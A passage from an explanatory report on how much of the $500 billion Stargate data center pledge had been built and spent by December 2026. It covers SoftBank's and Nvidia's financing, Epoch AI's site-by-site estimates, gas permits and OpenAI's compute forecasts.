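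SB Energy will build, own and operate the data center, and OpenAI will start paying only as capacity becomes available. OpenAI plans to pay out of its revenue and "capital raised from investors." SoftBank is one of the largest investors, so some of the money it has paid for OpenAI shares may come back to its subsidiary SB Energy as rent.

The companies have not given a price for the whole campus. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) put the power plant at $33 billion and the transmission lines at $4.2 billion, and cited a Wall Street Journal report that the site would hold hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. In June, *OpenAI in Early Talks for 10GW Data Center Lease in Ohio* (Oladimeji, 2026) gave an estimate of up to $500 billion for the full project, as much as the entire Stargate pledge. Nearly all of this money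 has only been announced, and OpenAI made the development conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing.

SB Energy expects to deliver the first 800 MW in 2028, so only a tenth of the leased capacity is scheduled to arrive before the pledge's four years end in January 2029. No date has been given for the other 7.2 GW except the end of construction in 2032. More than a tenth of the spending could still fall within the four years, since developers pay for land, turbines and power lines well before the computers arrive. Work on a first gas plant of about 2 GW is due to begin in early 2027, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026). But the plant still needs a state certificate, and in July Ohio's environmental agency found an application for a water-quality permit incomplete.

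It is also unclear whether the Pike County campus is part of Stargate. OpenAI did not use the name in its announcement. In April, four months before it signed the lease, it had already declared its 10 GW target met, so it did not need Pike County to reach that total. OpenAI has extended the name to other projects and could do so again, but for now there is no good reason to count the campus as a Stargate site.

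### How Nvidia's credit support works

SB Energy has to borrow years before it collects any rent, and its only tenant will be a company that lenders turned down in 2025 when it tried to build for itself. Nvidia has therefore offered credit support, a promise to cover losses if the tenant fails to pay. The promise applies to the land, power supply and building shells for the first 4.25 GW of IT power, but not to the chips, which Nvidia will supply. Nvidia has an option to extend its support to the remaining 3.75 GW.

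Data Center Frontier described how the guarantee works, based on Nvidia's filing with the US securities regulator. Nvidia owes nothing as long as OpenAI pays its rent. If OpenAI misses payments, or becomes insolvent and defaults on the lease, the owner has to find a new tenant or a buyer. Nvidia can help with that or take over a lease itself. Nvidia then pays the difference between the lease's guaranteed minimum value and what the owner has recovered. For example, if the guaranteed value were $60 billion and a new lease brought in $40 billion, Nvidia would pay $20 billion.

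Nvidia's payments cannot exceed $105 billion in total. The Wall Street Journal had earlier reported a possible $250 billion, according to REBusinessOnline's *OpenAI Signs 20-Year Lease at Nvidia-Backed Data Center Development in Pike County*. The $105 billion is a limit on a possible loss, not an investment in the campus. Nvidia's actual investment is the $1.5 billion in equity it agreed to put into SB Energy.

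OpenAI has agreed to reimburse Nvidia for anything it pays out. But Nvidia would have to pay in two cases, and in one of them, OpenAI's insolvency, that promise would be worth little. If OpenAI collapsed, Nvidia would also lose a major customer, and demand for AI data centers would probably fall, making a new tenant harder to find. The arrangement moves much of the risk from SB Energy and its lenders to Nvidia, but it does not protect the $64.6 billion that SoftBank has in OpenAI's shares.

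### The loss of July to September 2026

SoftBank's direct spending on power equipment has already gone badly. On November 10, the company reported a net loss of 1.115 trillion yen (about $7 billion) for July to September, its first quarterly loss in nearly two years. Analysts had expected a small profit, according to the Dow Jones report *SoftBank Group Shares Fall After Surprise Quarterly Loss* (Morningstar, 2026).

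SoftBank lost about $3.7 billion on changes to its orders of power-generation equipment for US data centers, including Pike County, according to EconoTimes' *SoftBank Books $3.73 Billion Loss on U.S. Power Generation Equipment* (2026), which cites SoftBank's filing. The company wrote off $2.85 billion in advances that suppliers will not refund and lost another $880 million on contract changes and settlements. It may recover up to $2.1 billion over ten years through rebates on future purchases, but it could not value the rebates and left them out of its accounts.

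Goto, the finance chief, said SoftBank had rushed to secure scarce equipment and now had to reassess whether it had bought the right things. Morningstar cited a Wall Street Journal report that SoftBank had reserved far more turbines than it could use. SoftBank had spent $9.5 billion on equipment for American AI infrastructure, but that figure is a poor measure of progress because part of the money bought nothing it will use.

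Falling valuations of other companies, such as the online retailer Coupang, added to the quarter's loss. SoftBank's results now depend heavily on the prices of its investments. It made a record profit of 2.9 trillion yen from April to September 2025, when its gain on OpenAI alone was 2.2 trillion yen, Jiji Press reported. It lost 768 billion yen in the same months of 2026.

### Musk's claim after the fundraising

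SoftBank has paid OpenAI $62.4 billion since March 2025, more than six times the "well under $10B" that Musk said it had secured, and it met the deadlines it had announced for the large installments. If Musk meant that SoftBank could never find money on this scale, he was wrong. His narrower claim about what it had secured in January 2025 is more plausible, because SoftBank planned to borrow even for its first payment that April. The $62.4 billion also bought shares in OpenAI, whereas Musk was disputing SoftBank's ability to pay for data centers.

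A less flattering reading is that SoftBank raised most of the money by borrowing, and that its ability to repay depends more and more on OpenAI. The margin loan depends on OpenAI directly, because OpenAI shares are its collateral. The bridge loan had no collateral, and bondholders are relying on SoftBank's finances as a whole, including its valuable stake in Arm. But SoftBank sold Nvidia and T-Mobile shares, which are easy to sell, and put much of its new money into a single private company that loses money. If OpenAI's value falls, SoftBank will find it harder to borrow when OpenAI is most likely to need more cash.

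SoftBank's shares had already lost more than half their value between June and November 2026. After reporting the November loss, Goto said it was not the time to invest aggressively.

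## What had been built and spent by December 2026

By December 2026, Abilene was the only US Stargate site where outside researchers had found computers running. Epoch AI estimates that its eight buildings and their chips had cost roughly $31 billion, or 6% of the $500 billion pledge. Epoch's site-by-site estimates are the most detailed public evidence of how much of Stargate exists.

### How Epoch AI estimates power and cost

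A large AI data center gives off so much heat that it needs rows of cooling units on the roof or beside the building, where they are visible in satellite images. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how its researchers count the units and their fans, estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and use that to estimate the power of the computers inside. If a company has disclosed how many chips a building holds, they calculate the power from the chips instead, which is more reliable. They date each stage of construction from images, building permits and company statements. At Abilene, they also looked at parked cars, because a finished building had many of them in neat rows.

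The cost estimate is much cruder. Epoch AI multiplies IT power by $38 billion per gigawatt, of which $26 billion is for servers and networking and $12 billion is for land, buildings and utilities. It uses the same rate for every site, regardless of the chips or the year. Abilene's $31.2 billion is therefore 824 MW multiplied by a standard rate, not a total of actual spending.

Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Its estimate for Abilene should be more accurate than most, because Crusoe has reported 103 MW for each building. A bigger problem in measuring the pledge is that Epoch AI adds a building's cost only when it believes the computers are running, so a campus with no computers running yet counts as zero, even if its owners have already spent billions of dollars on it. Satellite images also cannot show who paid, or whether the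 chips are working on a given day.

### Abilene through 2026

Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, last updated on November 1, 2026, gives this history:

| Date | Buildings running | IT power | Estimated cost | Main evidence for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 26, 2025 | 1 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion | Satellite image, Crusoe announcement |
| December 24, 2025 | 2 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion | State building filing, satellite image |
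| May 23, 2026 | 4 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion | Estimate from images and an Oracle post |
| September 10, 2026 | 6 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion | Oracle statement to investors |
| November 1, 2026 | 8 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion | Estimate from the pace of earlier buildings |

The September figure is the firmest of the 2026 entries. Clay Magouyrk of Oracle told investors that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings to its customer, but he gave no date for the last two. Epoch AI estimated those dates by comparing construction progress. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September, and Epoch AI assumed that Building 3 had needed seven more months from that point. But its own table lists Building 3 as starting in late May, eight months after September, which would move Building 8's start to the second half of November. All eight buildings may well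 have been running by December, but no company had confirmed it.

These estimates have changed before. In April, Epoch AI put Abilene's operational capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, or four buildings. It later cut the figure to 0.3 GW. Oracle had written on April 22 that only 200 MW was running. Another version of the Abilene estimate put the same four buildings at 421 MW and $15.9 billion, a much smaller difference.

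Crusoe finished the first two buildings about a year after starting them, the fastest construction measured by Cleanview, a firm that tracks data centers and power plants. The next two were late. Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* found that Crusoe's building permits gave March 2026 as the completion date, but that a Crusoe press release showed the buildings were still not online in June. If so, Epoch AI's date of May 23 is at least a week too early. Cleanview also cited a report by The Information that power and cooling problems had shut the site down for days at a time during its first winter, so OpenAI cannot always use the capacity counted as operational.

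Cleanview compared Abilene with a campus in New Carlisle, Indiana, that Amazon began building at about the same time for Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals. By Cleanview's count, New Carlisle passed 1 GW in March 2026, when it had five times Abilene's capacity. The gap had narrowed by November, when Epoch AI ranked Colossus 2, Elon Musk's data center in Memphis, first in the world with 1,246 MW of IT power, New Carlisle second with 1,037 MW and Abilene third with 824 MW. Abilene's chips could do about a quarter more computing than New Carlisle's, though.

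Cleanview attributed Amazon's lead to its use of the electricity grid, while Crusoe built a gas plant at Abilene to avoid waiting for a grid connection. This may be part of the explanation, but there is little evidence for it. The gas plant looked complete to Epoch AI in March, when Buildings 3 and 4 were not yet fully running, so something else may have delayed them. Amazon also had far more experience building data centers than Crusoe, which had never built a large one before Abilene.

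In March 2026, OpenAI canceled a possible 600 MW expansion near Abilene and chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Crusoe will build there for Microsoft instead, and those buildings will not count toward Stargate.

### The other six sites

The table below covers the other US sites that OpenAI and its partners announced in 2025. The figures are from Epoch AI, which last updated them between April and July 2026. Most are for IT power, which is lower than facility power for the same site.

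| Stargate site | Planned capacity | Operational capacity | Estimated cost so far | Estimated cost when complete | Expected completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shackelford County, Texas | 1,400 MW | 0 | $0 | $53.0 billion | November 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 1,750 MW | 0 | $0 | $66.3 billion | End of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 857 MW | 0 | $0 | $32.5 billion | End of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 902 MW | 0 | $0 | $34.2 billion | End of 2028 |
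| Saline Township, Michigan | 988 MW | 0 | $0 | $37.4 billion | End of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 300 MW (facility power) | 0 | No estimate | No estimate | Unknown |

The costs are listed as zero because of Epoch AI's rule about running computers, but builders were at work on all of the first five sites. Shackelford County is probably the furthest along. In *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, Epoch AI expects the first of the site's ten buildings to start running in August 2027 and the last in November 2028. At Port Washington, two buildings were about half roofed in July, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Wisconsin*. The latest image of the Michigan site in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, from March, shows only groundwork.

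Several of the end-of-2028 dates are cautious guesses. In *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, Epoch AI estimated the start of 2028 from the pace of comparable projects, then added a year because delays are more common than early finishes. Even the start of 2028 would be well after March 2027, when OpenAI's 18-month target for SoftBank's two sites runs out.

SoftBank and the electronics manufacturer Foxconn mainly use the Lordstown site as a factory for AI servers and other data center equipment. Satellite images in February showed some cleared land there but no large data center under construction. Lordstown has since banned new data centers, according to Epoch AI, which also reported local opposition to the Michigan site.

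### Gas permits and the November elections

The developers plan to power at least three of the seven sites with on-site gas equipment, because a grid connection can take years. This means they need permits for power plants as well as for data centers.

In September 2026, Governor Greg Abbott of Texas told the state's environmental regulator to pause all permits related to data centers. Six weeks later he lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. The regulator started approving permits again after the election, while Abbott was still in office (Foxhall, 2026, *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers*). The Shackelford County site was vulnerable to the pause because Vantage, the developer, was constructing all ten buildings at once with a permit for less than half the power they would need (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving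 Data Center Permits Again*).

The full permit came on November 19. Thomas reported the next day that it lets the power company VoltaGrid install 620 gas engines with a total capacity of 2,582 MW. The permit replaces an earlier one for 210 engines and 709 MW. Hinojosa takes office on January 19 and has said she has no power to stop data centers that already hold permits. The site therefore appears safe from her pause, but VoltaGrid still has to build the plant.

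Some critics object to how Texas permits gas plants. At Abilene, the developer used a series of permits for minor sources of pollution, an approach that can leave neighbors unaware of a plant until its exhaust stacks go up. Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, told The Texas Tribune that "all of this should have been rolled into one permit."

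The New Mexico site has a less certain power supply. Its developers plan up to 2.45 GW of fuel cells, which generate electricity from gas without burning it, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In March 2026 the state's Land Office blocked a pipeline that would have delivered the gas. Environmental groups have also asked federal regulators to allow more time for public comment, a step that Cleanview thought could delay the project by years. Construction continued, and by June structural work had begun on the main buildings, so the developers could finish them and have no gas to power them.

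The November elections also made OpenAI less sure of its plans for 2027. Candidates who favored restrictions on data centers won in several states, and Thomas calculated that newly elected governors could pause 41% of the country's planned data centers. OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expected capacity for 2027, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). In public it sounded more confident, and Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026) reported that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, intended to continue the expansion. Both reports can be true, since OpenAI could keep building while lowering its forecast for that year.

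OpenAI also offered concessions. It published new data center policies on November 5, two days after the midterms (ABC News, *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections*, 2026). It promised to cover its own power bills and post financial guarantees (Gioino, *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*, 2026). These promises may win over some local officials, but they also raise the cost of each site.

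### The share of the pledge spent

By early December 2026, about 47% of the pledge's four years had passed. The amount spent by then depends on what one counts:

| What the total includes | Amount | Share of $500 billion | Share of the first $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six Abilene buildings that Oracle had delivered | $23.4 billion | 5% | 23% |
| All eight Abilene buildings, by Epoch AI's estimate | $31.2 billion | 6% | 31% |
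| All eight Abilene buildings, at reported prices | $55 billion | 11% | 55% |
| The same, plus a third of construction costs at five other sites | $79 billion | 16% | 79% |

The $55 billion consists of $15 billion that Crusoe and its partners arranged for the buildings and $40 billion that Oracle reportedly planned to spend on chips. Epoch AI's standard rate gives about $10 billion for the buildings and $21 billion for the chips. For the buildings, the $15 billion figure is more convincing. Cleanview reported that Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that the company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. If he meant per gigawatt of IT power, that comes to about $16 billion for Abilene.

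The lower figure for the chips may be more accurate. Oracle reportedly ordered about 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Each GB200 is a unit with two processors, although people in the industry often use the name for a single processor. Abilene has room for about 400,000 processors, so if Oracle ordered 400,000 full units, half would have to go elsewhere and Abilene's share of the bill would be about $20 billion.

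The last row is a guess at the upper end. The five other sites with cost estimates have a planned 5.9 GW of IT power, so at $12 billion per gigawatt their construction would cost about $71 billion, excluding chips. The guess assumes that a third of this, $24 billion, has been spent, which is probably generous because most buildings at these sites had no roof when Epoch AI last checked. The true total could still be higher if Oracle or SoftBank has paid large deposits for chips. The totals exclude the CoreWeave and Amazon capacity that OpenAI counts toward its 10 GW target, because there are no comparable cost estimates for it.

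Even the highest total, with all $9.5 billion of SoftBank's power equipment added, is below the $100 billion that the companies said they would begin deploying "immediately." Some of that equipment is for Pike County, which is not a Stargate site. The companies did not break their word, because they promised only to begin, but nearly two years is a long time to deploy money they described as immediate.

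Spending should rise steeply in 2027 and 2028, because chips and servers account for about two-thirds of a site's cost and go in last. Comparing 6% of the money with 47% of the time therefore makes progress on the full $500 billion look worse than it is. If the builders finish all six sites with cost estimates by the end of 2028, those sites will have cost $255 billion by Epoch AI's figures, about half the pledge. At the higher price of $46 billion per gigawatt of facility power, derived from the reported costs at Abilene, the same sites would cost about $430 billion. Either way, the companies would need more sites, or more expensive ones, to reach $500 billion in time.

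Most of the money spent at Abilene came from companies other than OpenAI, which will use the site. Oracle paid for the chips, which Epoch AI estimates were about two-thirds of the total. Crusoe and its partners paid for the buildings, mostly with borrowed money. Bisnow's *OpenAI Identifies 5 New Data Center Sites For $500B Stargate Venture* put the debt and equity for the second phase alone at $11.6 billion. Oracle is the only one of the joint venture's four founders known to have put capital into the site.

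Three much larger sums sometimes mentioned alongside Stargate don't belong in these totals. SoftBank's $64.6 billion bought shares in OpenAI, and Oracle's $300 billion contract is for computing that OpenAI will mostly buy in future years. Any money from either that reaches Oracle helps repay the cost of chips already included in the totals. OpenAI's yearly spending on computing is largely rent and also covers data centers outside Stargate.

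### OpenAI's computing forecasts

The same distinction applies to OpenAI's forecasts of its total computing bill through 2030. The forecast was $600 billion in February 2026, and OpenAI later raised it to $750 billion and then to $856 billion, a total increase of 43%.

Each of these forecasts is larger than the Stargate pledge, but OpenAI could spend all $856 billion without the pledge being met. The forecasts are of what OpenAI expects to pay to use computers, whereas the pledge was to invest in building new data centers in the United States. They also run almost two years past January 2029 and cover computing from all of OpenAI's suppliers, including capacity abroad and in data centers that Microsoft or Amazon would have built anyway. A higher forecast makes it easier for Oracle and the developers to justify borrowing, provided their lenders believe OpenAI can pay.
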